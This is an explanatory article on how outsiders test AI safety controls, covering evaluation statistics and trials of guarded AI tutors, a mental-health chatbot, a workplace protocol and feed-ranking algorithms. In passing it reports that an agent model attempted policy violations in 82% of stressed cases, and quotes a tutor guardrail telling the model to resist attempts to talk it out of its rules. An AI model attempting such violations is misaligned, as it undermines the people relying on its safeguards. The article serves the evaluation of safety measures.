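# Outside tests of AI safety controls: field trials, audits and challenges

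## What an outside test of a safety control has to show

An AI safety control is anything added to an AI system, or to the way people use it, to reduce harm. Examples include a filter that blocks requests for weapon designs, a training method that makes a chatbot less likely to deceive its users, a warning above an answer about medicines, and a school rule that pupils attempt a problem before they ask the AI. Developers test such controls themselves and publish the results, usually in the report that accompanies a new model. An outside test is a check by people who did not build the control, such as teachers, doctors, academics, journalists, government institutes and hired hackers. These testers have very different amounts of access, and they often mean different things when they conclude that a control "works".

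### The chain from control to harm

For a control to reduce harm, five things have to hold, in this order:

1. The control is present in the version of the system that people use.
2. It triggers when it should.
3. It changes the model's output.
4. The changed output changes what people do.
5. Harm falls.

A filter meant to stop a chatbot from writing scam emails may fail to protect people for several reasons. The company may install it in the chat app but forget the interface that programmers use. The filter may miss requests in Welsh. It may block the email requested but let through a slightly vaguer one. Even if it blocks the email completely, the scammer may get one from another company's chatbot, and the victims would lose as much money as before.

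Online platforms have a system for labelling AI-generated content, but outside tests found that it often fails to label such content. In October 2025 the online publication Indicator put 516 posts with AI-made images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, all of which had promised to label such material. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them. When Indicator repeated the test in March 2026, every platform except Instagram had improved, but the best two still labelled only 67% of the posts, and Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images.

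Suppose it did trigger every time. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested what happens next. They showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message in favour of one of four little-discussed policies. At random, they told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it. The messages moved support for the policies by 9.74 percentage points on average, and the label made no detectable difference to that. Readers took in the warning and were persuaded anyway. (These were sober written arguments on obscure topics in 2024, so the result does not settle what a label does to a fake video of a candidate.)

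A failure early in the chain is decisive, but a success there leaves the later steps to be tested. Instagram left 90 of 105 images unlabelled, so we know without an experiment on readers that its labels did nothing about those 90. A platform that labelled all 105 would still have to show that the labels affect readers.

The word "behaviour" causes much confusion because it can mean the model's or the user's. A developer who reports safer behaviour nearly always means the model's, which can itself be measured in two ways. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) separates the violations a model attempts from those that take effect. Under one kind of stress, Meta's Llama 3.1 model had an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%. The guardrails around the model stopped half of the attempted violations, which is a real benefit, but anyone who counted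 only the completed violations would have missed how often the model attempted them.

Most published tests show only that a control triggers or that the model's output changes. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews in which most safety evaluations look at single responses to prompts that researchers wrote. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) likewise describes evaluations that leave out the user, the interface and the setting. Even *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 186 release reports from developers and 248 later sources, excluded effects on people and society because they depend on how someone deploys the model. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) had already argued for tests of the people who use a system as well as of the system alone, and added that even those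 would not be enough. Progress has probably been slow because such tests take longer. A researcher can run ten thousand prompts overnight, but a trial that covers a school term takes months.

### Adopters, auditors and challengers

Who can test which link depends a good deal on where the tester stands.

An adopter is a person or organisation, such as a school or clinic, that uses a control in ordinary life or work but did not build it. Adopters can watch what people do with the control on, and they can leave it off for some users and compare. Prompting a model in a laboratory cannot replace this. But adopters mostly cannot see inside the system. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run experiments on how AI access changes human performance. A recurring worry was that the developer might change the model during a study. One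 interviewee described a model that began refusing far more requests after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. A school in that position might credit a new classroom rule with an improvement caused by the developer's update.

An auditor checks a developer's claim against evidence, sometimes with access to material that the public cannot see. Outsiders need that access to learn whether a control is present in every version of a product, or what the developer's unpublished tests found. But the company being audited grants the access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want audits to replace companies "grading their own homework", though they concede in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers can now substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that uses non-public information.

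A challenger tries to make a control fail, or enters a rival control in the same test. Challengers find failures that nobody thought to list, and one failure that others can reproduce proves that the failure is possible. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that none is possible. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates how weak ("red-teaming" means attacking a system to test it). If a model gives a harmful answer to one in every 100 prompts on average, a tester has less than a 5% chance of seeing 299 clean answers in a row. If the rate is one in 10,000, it takes about 30,000 clean answers in a row to reach the same 5% threshold.

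Telling a bad rate from a better one is harder still. Suppose a developer says a control has halved the harm rate, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and a tester runs 520 prompts without a failure. The chance of this result was 59% at the old rate and 77% at the new one. The ratio of the first probability to the second, 0.77, measures the strength of the evidence, and a ratio of 1 would mean the result provided no evidence either way.

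Skilled attackers can test a system better than a fixed list of prompts can, but only if they succeed more often against unsafe systems than safe ones. Kaur calculates that if a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, a single failure gives the tester as much evidence of safety as roughly 4,400 clean prompts on a harm with a rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that breaks 90% of both kinds gives the tester no evidence, so the share of attacks that succeed, which most reports print, is a poor guide by itself.

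A tester's independence is separate from their role, and the developer may well be paying a challenger or an auditor. *FLARE-AI* (2026) distinguishes between in-house, contracted and independent evaluation. Contracted outsiders can do honest work, but it is useful to know about the contract.

### What would have happened anyway

Suppose a company installs a filter on the chatbot that its staff use, and harmful incidents fall from 40 to 25 per 10,000 conversations. The company announces that the filter has cut incidents by more than a third. Now suppose that comparable offices, where nobody installed the filter, went from 40 to 27 over the same months. Perhaps the developer updated the model, or the staff got used to it. Either way, 13 of the 15 would have gone without the filter:

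(40 − 25) − (40 − 27) = 2

The filter accounts for 2 of the 15.

The offices without the filter are the control group: the people or cases that do not get the safety control and so show what would have happened without it. (The two uses of "control" are an accident of vocabulary. The control group is the one without the safety control.)

The comparison in that example works only if the offices were comparable to begin with. If careful managers asked for the filter and careless ones did not, the offices differed before anyone installed it. Random assignment removes this problem. If somebody draws lots to decide which offices get the filter, careful and careless offices should be split about evenly between the two groups, as should every other difference, including those nobody has thought of.

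Comparing users who switched on a safety feature with those who left it off can mislead, because the two groups may have differed beforehand. A study outside AI shows how much this matters. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2020), in *What Do Workplace Wellness Programs Do?*, randomly offered a wellness programme to 3,300 employees of an American university and excluded 1,534 others. Over the first year, they found no significant effect on 40 of 42 outcomes, including every measure of medical spending. When they instead compared employees who took part with those who did not, as earlier studies had, they found savings like those the earlier studies had reported. But the participants had already been spending $1,384 a year less on medical care before the programme began.

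Randomising individuals is not always sensible, because colleagues talk and share tricks and passwords. J-PAL's *The limited impact of US workplace wellness programs* discusses the university study alongside a trial that randomised whole worksites at a chain of warehouse stores and also found no effect on health or costs. The experts whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expect it to be harder to keep a control group separate with AI than with drugs, since people in the group can open a chatbot on their phones. One of them also said that companies mostly miss the chance to run an experiment almost free when they cannot give a new tool to everyone at once. They could choose who gets it first at random, or at least by something unrelated to the users.

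Random assignment does not control who agrees to enter an experiment. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in which software developers submitted their tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each. Some developers declined to join because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they were holding back tasks they did not want to do without it. The tasks most likely to show a benefit were therefore left out of the draw, and METR concluded that its estimate was probably too low. A trial of a safety control that people dislike could make the opposite error and overestimate the benefit, if only patient people sign up.

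The result of such a comparison is an effect size, which is simply how big the difference is, in units that mean something. In the invented example it is 2 incidents per 10,000 conversations, or about 7% of what the other offices had. A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well; a 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true value 95 times in 100. Say each set of offices logged 100,000 conversations after the installation, which makes 250 incidents with the filter and 270 without. The interval then runs from about 6.5 fewer incidents per 10,000 to about 2.5 more, so the filter may have made things slightly worse. With a million conversations on each side it narrows to between roughly 0.6 and 3.4 fewer, and the company can fairly say that the filter helps a little. (Both sums take the starting rates as equal and the incidents as independent.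 If a few reckless people cause most of them, the real intervals are wider.)

An interval also shows which effects a "no effect" result rules out. In the labelling experiment, Gallegos and colleagues estimated the difference between the AI label and no label at 0.11 points, with an interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label may still have had a small effect, but the interval excludes a reduction of two points or more, which would be at least a fifth of the message's ten-point effect.

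Somebody still has to decide what counts as an incident, preferably without knowing which offices have the filter. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a review of medical trials, found that graders who know who received the treatment probably overstate its benefit. *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* cites earlier estimates of this exaggeration, ranging from 27% to 68%.

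### Saying in advance what will count

If researchers measure forty outcomes, at least one will usually improve by chance. Preregistration addresses this by having them publicly record, before the data are in, which outcomes they will use and how they will analyse them.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) looked at 55 large American trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered in advance, and 17 of them reported a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 published later had registered, and 2 reported such a benefit. Because this compares earlier trials with later ones, registration may not explain the difference, and perhaps the later drugs were just worse. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, which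 they could have reported as a success if they had not registered. In psychology, however, *Preregistration in practice* compared preregistered studies with similar ones that were not preregistered and did not find the expected reduction in positive results, although the preregistered studies had larger samples.

Preregistration does little to constrain researchers if nobody compares it with the final paper. Few people do, which may be one reason the practice disappoints. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) compared the reported outcomes with the registered ones for every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks. They found discrepancies that needed correcting in 58 of 67 trials, and researchers had added 365 new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials, and the journals printed 23 of the letters.

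When a control has been tested in only one trial, readers should discount the measured effect somewhat, even if the trial was well run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) notes that when other teams repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences, the effects are typically less than half the original size.

### Ways to declare a false success

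A project that wants its control to have worked, and most do, can arrive at that conclusion without anyone telling a lie:

- It chooses the outcome afterwards, from among the many it measured, and reports the one that improved.
- It makes a weak comparison, for instance between a new model and an old one, although *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that safety scores often rise simply because models become more capable.
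- It supplies its own grader, which is risky even when the grader is a machine: in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) every AI judge in one test of medical answers ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, and hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias.
- It tries the control on volunteers only, who may be the people least likely to come to harm in the first place.
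- It publishes only the good results, and since three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their experts will probably stay unpublished for commercial or security reasons, an outsider often cannot tell discretion from embarrassment.

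## A school trial of an AI tutor with and without guardrails

In the autumn of 2023, nearly a thousand pupils at a large high school in Turkey took part in an experiment with AI maths tutors. Some had a plain chatbot, some had one with guardrails (instructions that limit what a model does for its user), and some had no AI. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested whether pupils who practise with a chatbot learn less, and whether guardrails prevent that. A pupil who lets the chatbot do the exercises and can't do them alone afterwards has suffered a modest harm by the standards of AI safety, but an exam can measure it within a single lesson. The researchers could therefore examine both how the guardrails changed the chatbot's output and whether they protected the pupils.

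### Three groups and one exam

The team ran four 90-minute sessions in each of about fifty classes, covering roughly 15% of the term's maths. In each session, a teacher first went over a topic on the board. Pupils then worked through practice problems, the only part that differed between the groups. Finally, everyone sat an exam with books and laptops closed, in which each problem closely resembled a practice problem. The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades.

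One group practised with textbooks and notes. The second had laptops with a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. The model had hidden instructions to help with the problem and follow the student's instructions carefully. The third group had the same model and chat window, but the model's instructions were much longer.

These longer instructions were the guardrails. They told GPT-4 to give hints but never the full solution, to ask pupils for their own work first, and to ignore attempts to talk it out of these rules. They also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT-4 needed the solutions because the plain version was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times.

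The team assigned whole classes to the groups, using a program that balanced the groups and kept within the supply of laptops. The school had already filled its ordinary classes at random, so each pupil's group was effectively random too. The main analysis excludes the honours classes, which were not filled at random, leaving 839 pupils. Graduate students from two Turkish universities marked the papers blind so that teachers' expectations of their own pupils could not affect the scores.

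The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the detailed results. The scores below are percentages of the available marks, adjusted for differences such as pupils' earlier grades.

| Group | Practice | Exam without AI | Pupils' view of their own exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28.4 | 32.1 | (baseline) |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 | about the same as the no-AI group |
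| Tutor with guardrails | 64.5 | 31.7 | better than the no-AI group |

Pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than the no-AI group, which used only books, but 17% lower in the exam. Pupils with the guarded tutor scored 127% higher than the no-AI group in practice, and their exam marks did not differ significantly from that group's.

The team's reported standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 30% around the 17% loss. The team also preregistered a simpler analysis that compares average marks directly, and it puts the loss at 3.5 points, or about 11%, instead of 5.4 points. Adjusting for earlier grades, as the 17% estimate does, is sensible, and both analyses show a loss, but the abstract gives only the larger figure.

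### Why the third group matters

If the researchers had left out the plain chatbot, they would have found only that pupils with the guarded tutor did about as well as pupils with books. The main conclusion would have been that AI tutoring does no harm, and nobody could have told whether the guardrails had prevented harm or the tutor would have been harmless without them.

If the trial had left out the pupils without AI, it would have shown only that the guarded tutor beat the plain one by 2.8 points in the preregistered comparison (95% interval 0.5 to 5.2). A company could then have advertised the guarded tutor as raising exam marks, even though it did no more for marks than the textbook that pupils already had.

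Comparing all three groups shows that the guardrails removed most or all of the damage, but not that the guarded tutor improved on ordinary study. The interval for the guarded tutor runs from about 9% worse than no AI to about 7% better, so the trial could have missed a small harm or a small benefit. Pupils took the exam straight after the practice, and the team did not test what they remembered a month later.

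The trial's three groups cannot show whether it mattered more that the guarded tutor had the correct solutions or that it withheld them from pupils. Bastani and colleagues offer indirect evidence that withholding the answers mattered more. On problems where the plain chatbot often reasoned wrongly, its users did worse in practice, but the team found no sign that the errors carried over to the matching exam problems. Pupils who had read a wrong method and believed it should have repeated it in the exam, so this suggests that they had merely copied it. The chat logs are consistent with this. The most common message to the plain chatbot was a request for the answer, whereas by the fourth session pupils with the guarded tutor most often opened with an attempt of their own. This evidence seems fairly convincing, though a fourth group, whose chatbot had the correct solutions and was free to give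 them out, would have separated the two effects directly.

The researchers did not work for OpenAI, so in that sense this was an outside test of GPT-4. It was an inside test of the tutor, however, because the researchers wrote the guardrails they tested, and the co-author who led the work on the teaching materials had once headed the school's maths department. Preregistration and blind marking limit how far the team's hopes could have influenced the result, but they do not show that another school could write equally good instructions.

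### What the pupils thought

After each exam, the pupils answered a short survey. Those who had used the plain chatbot did worse in the exam than pupils without AI, but did not think they had done worse or learned less. Those who had used the guarded tutor thought they had done better than pupils without AI, but they had not. The survey also asked how many minutes of exam time pupils would give up to have AI help. Users of the plain chatbot offered about two minutes more than the no-AI group, and users of the guarded tutor offered nearly four minutes more.

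Users sometimes judge AI's effect on their learning more accurately than this. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) let some American undergraduates use AI in a study session and asked everyone a week later how much it had helped, or would have helped, their test scores. Students who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0 percentage points on average, while students who had not been allowed it guessed 25.5. It took a test to find out which group had judged well, and the measured gain was 3.9 points.

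### Later trials of guarded tutors

The Turkish trial used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is long obsolete, so its figures are only of historical interest. Current models rarely get school exercises wrong, so supplying the tutor with solutions is now mostly redundant. The other guardrail, refusing to give students the answers, could still matter, but later trials have produced conflicting results on how much.

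In the main experiment by Contractor and Reyes, 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Those who could use ordinary ChatGPT, without any guardrails, scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on an unaided test the same day and 0.21 higher a week later. (A standard deviation measures how widely marks spread. A gain of 0.2 would move a student from the middle of the class past about eight in every hundred classmates.)

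So a plain chatbot does not always harm learning. The results may differ from Turkey's because of how people used the AI. Of the American students who used it, 61% had it explain things and did the writing themselves. Another 9% had it do the work, and their essays were much better than the control group's on the day, but that advantage had gone a week later, when they worked without AI. However, students chose how to use the AI, and those who delegated may already have been less interested. Contractor and Reyes report that in trials by Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), people who asked the AI for hints later did better alone than people who asked for answers, but the same caution applies.

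To avoid that problem, researchers have to randomise the guidance itself. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish trial, that did so while giving everyone the same AI tool. In four, steering people towards learning raised their later test scores, mostly by 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations, with one outlier at 0.78. In one of the four, Sebastian Gallegos (not the Gallegos of the labelling experiment) gave students in Chile guidance on using a course assistant to learn. More of them used it like a tutor, and the share who passed the final exam rose by 12 percentage points. Steering did not raise scores in the other two experiments, although in one of them, by Franco and colleagues, written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot.

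A guardrail can also sound sensible without clearly helping students. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, tested a rule similar to the common school requirement that pupils try by themselves before they ask the AI. They gave 334 students in Berlin 25 minutes with a textbook chapter. One group had an AI tutor throughout, another got it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and a third had no AI. The students with free access did best, at 0.34 standard deviations above the no-AI group. Those who had to wait were only 0.13 above it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that the group with the waiting rule would beat the group with free access.

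The rule may have backfired, but the evidence is uncertain. The gap between the two AI groups was 0.21, and if the rule made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 times in 100. The difference is described as significant in the abstract and as marginally significant in the body of the paper, which is fairer. Either way, the trial doesn't support the rule. If the researchers had compared only the waiting group with the free-access group, they could have missed that AI helped at all.

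Smaller trials have other problems. At the University of Tehran, Amanlou, Amou-Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Access*, divided 50 statistics students into groups with no AI, unrestricted AI, and AI with training in how to learn from it. The training changed behaviour, with trained students following 3.2 of six rules on average, against 2.4 among those with unrestricted access. But only 37 students remained in the final analysis, and for the exam comparison the team regrouped them by how they had used the AI, which moved four students to different groups. This defeats the purpose of assigning students to groups, so the team reports the guided group's better quiz marks as an association.

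Trials run by developers may not include the comparison that a buyer needs. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google's LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, human tutors checked every message that an AI drafted for pupils in five British schools. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with almost no changes, and the pupils did at least as well as others who chatted with human tutors. The trial is useful evidence about supervised AI, but no pupil received unchecked drafts, so it could not measure how much harm the checking prevented.

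### A mental-health chatbot and an office protocol

The same gap is easier to miss in a trial that is explicitly about guardrails. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025) describes a two-week trial of Woebot, an app that leads people through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy. The trial randomly assigned 81 adults to a version that used a language model and 79 to an older version that followed fixed rules. The language-model version's guardrails included instructions not to diagnose or give medical advice, a filter for off-topic messages, and a classifier that stopped messages about self-harm from reaching the model.

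After the trial, members of the study team read all 2,207 texts that the model had generated and found no violation of the guardrails, which they reported as a 100% success rate. The trial cannot show whether the guardrails prevented any violations, because nobody used the model without them. It compared generated text with scripted text and found broadly similar satisfaction and no serious adverse events, but the sample was too small to test for differences.

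Zero violations in 2,207 texts is also weaker evidence than "100%" suggests. If the true rate were 1 in 740, a sample of that size would still contain no violations about 5% of the time, even on the generous assumption that the texts are independent. The reviewers came from the team that had built the guardrails, and they checked the texts against the team's own list of rules. One response that passed told a user with a hangover that drinking too much "can mean having a good time and creating memories". The team flagged it as undesirable, but it didn't count against the 100% because it broke no rule on the list.

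*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Microsoft researchers tested a rule for using AI and got an unwelcome result. In the trial, 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap worked in pairs on a one-page plan for adopting AI. Everyone had Microsoft's assistant, Copilot. Half the pairs used it as they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then ask Copilot to write a draft from the transcript. The procedure was meant to improve the work rather than reduce harm, but a safety team could easily impose a similar one and would run into the same difficulties.

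Pairs who followed their own habits averaged 15.63 points out of 22, while pairs assigned to the protocol averaged 10.68. In the first group, 4.1% of pairs failed to produce a document, compared with 26.8% in the second. Many pairs under the protocol never met. The few who followed the protocol fully still scored well below the comparison group, though they were self-selected. Employees' ratings of the experience did not differ significantly between the groups.

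The size of that gap is doubtful. All the free-form pairs worked in the morning and all the protocol pairs in the afternoon, so tiredness may account for some of it. Farach and colleagues calculate that, to explain the gap, tiredness would need an effect nearly three times as large as the biggest in the research they cite. A language model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher marks. Adjusting for length shrinks the gap from 5.0 points to 3.3. The study was also not preregistered. Still, the missing documents do not depend on a grader's judgment, and Microsoft had no obvious reason to make its own protocol look bad. An employer considering whether to require such a procedure should try it on some teams first.

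### What makes these trials hard to run

Keeping the groups apart takes a lot of work. In the Turkish school, the no-AI classes had no devices, and a teacher and another staff member watched every class that had them. Five class sessions that were meant to use AI went without it because laptops arrived late, the software failed, or the teacher did not realise it was an AI lesson. The team still counted these classes in their assigned groups, which keeps the random comparison intact, and found that leaving them out barely changed the results. In Berlin, two students kept a forbidden window open during the test, even though the experimenters had blocked other websites and were watching the room.

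Only about 70% of the American undergraduates who were allowed to use AI did so. Access raised their group's average on the first test by 7.2 points, so if permission alone had no effect, those who used AI must have gained about 10 points on average. Similarly, if half the pupils evaded a guardrail by opening another chatbot, it would look half as effective as it is for pupils who don't evade it. A school deciding whether to buy the guardrail needs the average effect across all pupils, and someone trying to improve it also needs the effect on those who don't evade it.

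People's skill with AI varies even more than their use of it. METR published an account of a biology trial by one of the people who ran it. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted basic laboratory work with either AI or only the internet. AI made no significant difference to how many completed the core tasks, but 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although pictures might have helped it diagnose a failed experiment. A trial like this measures the model and its users together, and the users will improve. An expert whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that people conflate how well users do with AI today with how well they would do after a few years of practice. For a safety control, performance after practice is often the greater worry, because people also get better at evading the control.

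New models come out faster than trials can be run and published. The biology trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, and four new frontier models came out during its eight weeks. The Turkish trial ran in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2025. Contractor and Reyes, in a paper dated October 2026, report on students who used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Paskov and colleagues list fixed copies of a model as a remedy for updates during a study. Fixed copies keep the comparison consistent, but the results then describe an old model. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors for an American graduate admissions test, treats each combination of model and reasoning setting as a separate tutor, which at least makes clear which model a result is about.

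The METR account proposes large trials, perhaps twice a year, to check whether the quick tests that developers run on every release still predict what people can do. In the meantime, companies would release models based on the quick tests and tighten the safeguards if a trial went badly. This works for a chatbot on a company's own servers, but not for a model that people have already downloaded.

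## Five rival feed algorithms tested against one control group

Facebook, X and Reddit use AI to rank the posts each person sees, largely by how likely that person is to click, reply or keep watching. Critics think this favours posts that stir up anger at political opponents, and researchers have proposed many other ways to rank a feed. Outsiders have had few chances to try these ideas on real users, because only the platforms can change their own algorithms. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a project of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, got around this with a browser extension that altered feeds on participants' own computers. It tested five alternative algorithms at once during the 2024 American presidential election. Four were designed to reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties, and the fifth to improve people's knowledge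 of the news.

### An open call, eight finalists and three winners

The call for entries, CHAI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (January 2024), offered $60,000 in prizes and a trial with real users for up to five winners. Each team had to submit a working prototype and say which outcome it expected to change. A panel of academics would judge whether the theory behind an entry was plausible, whether the effect would be large enough for the trial to detect, and whether the change was desirable. Entries would be anonymous, and judges would stand aside if they had a conflict of interest.

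The Prosocial Ranking Challenge received 21 entries, and the judges chose eight finalists. One of them, Jana Lasser, wanted to warn people against scrolling further when their feeds had nothing good left to show. Another, Alex Moehring, proposed pushing down links to unreliable news sites. Neither idea reached the trial. The number of algorithms that the organisers could test depended on how many participants they could recruit, and according to the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* they picked three winners. They gave the other two places to algorithms of their own choosing, which used software from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. (The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* page refers to "five winners", but only three came through the competition.)

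In a contest like this, the judges commit to their choices before anyone has results, so nobody can quietly test twenty algorithms and publish only the best three. Sharing a control group also means far fewer participants are needed. The trial had 2,729 people in its control group and about 1,400 with each algorithm, or roughly 9,700 in total. Five separate trials with control groups that size would have needed about 20,600.

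However, the rules probably favoured mild algorithms. The organisers asked for changes that would not make people want to leave the experiment, since unequal drop-out could spoil the comparison. That is sensible for the trial, but the safety controls that protect people best might also annoy them.

### What the algorithms did to the feed

When a participant opened one of the three sites in a desktop browser, the extension collected the first batch of posts, usually about 50, and sent their text to the project's server. The server sent back a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. Advertisements and posts without text stayed where they were. The extension also sent the control group's posts to the server, which returned them unchanged after the same half-second delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between the groups. Participants did not know which version they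 had.

The organisers' two algorithms only changed the order of posts and comments. The first, "Uprank Bridging", moved items up if Jigsaw's software, Perspective, gave them high scores for qualities such as reasoning, compassion, curiosity and respect. ("Bridging" content appeals across political divides.) The second, "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", used the same scores but subtracted points for things such as insults, threats, fearmongering and moral outrage. Both moved the average item by about 30% of the length of the batch.

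The contest winners brought in new posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of each feed, mainly with posts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had labelled as ideologically surprising. The model's instructions included the example of a post about Texas producing more solar energy than California. Diverse Approval replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, rated as interesting and valuable to both an average Republican and an average Democrat. The algorithm's designers did not systematically check those ratings. Add News inserted posts from 95 reputable news outlets of varied politics, matched to topics already in the person's feed. These posts made up at most 15% of what the person saw each day.

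### A small fall in polarisation

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured polarisation with two pairs of questions. They asked people how warmly they felt towards each party's voters, on a scale from 0 to 100, and how comfortable they were having friends from each party. The polarisation index is the gap between people's answers about their own side and about the other side. Across all five algorithms together, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from about 0.004 to 0.05.

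On the warmth scale alone, the gap fell by 1.5 points, from an average of about 40. Polarisation on this scale has risen by about 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so the paper compares the fall to reversing two and a half years of that rise. The abstract presents the fall as part of a result that is significant at the 5% level, but the fall is not significant at that level by itself (p is about 0.06). The paper also describes participants as warmer towards the other side and cooler towards their own. Neither change is significant separately, so the trial does not show which of them narrowed the gap.

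The table gives each algorithm's results. The first two columns of results are in standard deviations, and the last is in minutes a day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| Algorithm | People | Polarisation | User experience | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
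| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| Add News | 1,444 | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |

An index of user experience got slightly worse overall, by 0.038 standard deviations. It covers, for example, whether people had learned something useful on a platform or seen something there that was bad for the world. Stray and colleagues detected no effect on well-being, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, or beliefs about the other side's support for it. They also detected no effect on knowledge of the news, even with Add News.

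Platforms care most about how long people stay. The paper reports that daily time fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook (roughly 7%) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (roughly 11%), but rose by 0.32 minutes on X (roughly 11%). The preregistered measure was total time across the three platforms. It fell by 0.19 minutes, or 11 seconds, out of about eight and a half minutes a day, which was not significant at the 5% level.

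The published time figures may describe only the two Jigsaw-based algorithms. In the supplement, the effects for all five algorithms together match the effects for those two to within 0.001 of a minute on every platform, even though Diverse Approval moved time on X sharply in the opposite direction. This is probably because the analysis compared users who had joined on the same day and were the same number of days from their start date. It gave the control group start dates that fit the Jigsaw algorithms, which began in September. The contest winners began in October, so most of their users would have had no match in the control group and contributed nothing to the estimate. A simple average of the five separate estimates puts the rise on X at about 0.13 minutes, less than half the published figure. The polarisation analysis doesn't have this problem because it did not match people in this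 way.

### Five chances to find something

If an algorithm does nothing, a test at the 5% level will still call its effect significant 1 time in 20. With five useless algorithms and five independent tests, the chance of at least one false success is much higher:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.23

So a company that tests five useless controls and reports only the best has nearly one chance in four of announcing a success.

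The five tests in the Challenge were not fully independent, because every algorithm was compared with the same control group. If that group became more polarised for some unrelated reason, all five algorithms would look good. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that sharing a control group lowers the chance of at least one false success to about 20%, but raises the chance of two or more from about 2% to nearly 4%. Two algorithms reached significance, so luck alone is an unlikely but possible explanation.

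Stray and colleagues are also encouraged that all five estimates point towards less polarisation. Because the algorithms share one control group, this would happen about 1 time in 9 even if none of them had any effect on polarisation. It is therefore much weaker evidence than it would be with five separate control groups, where the chance would be 1 in 32.

The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the five algorithms would have to pass at 1% instead of 5%. Judging by the rounded figures in the paper, Add News would fall almost exactly at that threshold, and Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic would just miss it. Stray and colleagues do not report a correction of this kind. Their main test instead pooled all five algorithms and compared them with the control group. This tests only whether algorithms that informed researchers design reduce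 polarisation on average, so there is only one chance of a false success. Pooling also gives a more precise estimate because it uses data from everyone, but it does not show which algorithm a platform should install.

The authors say they preregistered the pooling. Without preregistration, they could have decided to pool only after seeing that most of the separate results were weak. Outsiders can't confirm the claim from the October 2024 version of Beknazar-Yuzbashev's registry entry, *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024), because it lists the outcomes but hides the design until the end of the trial.

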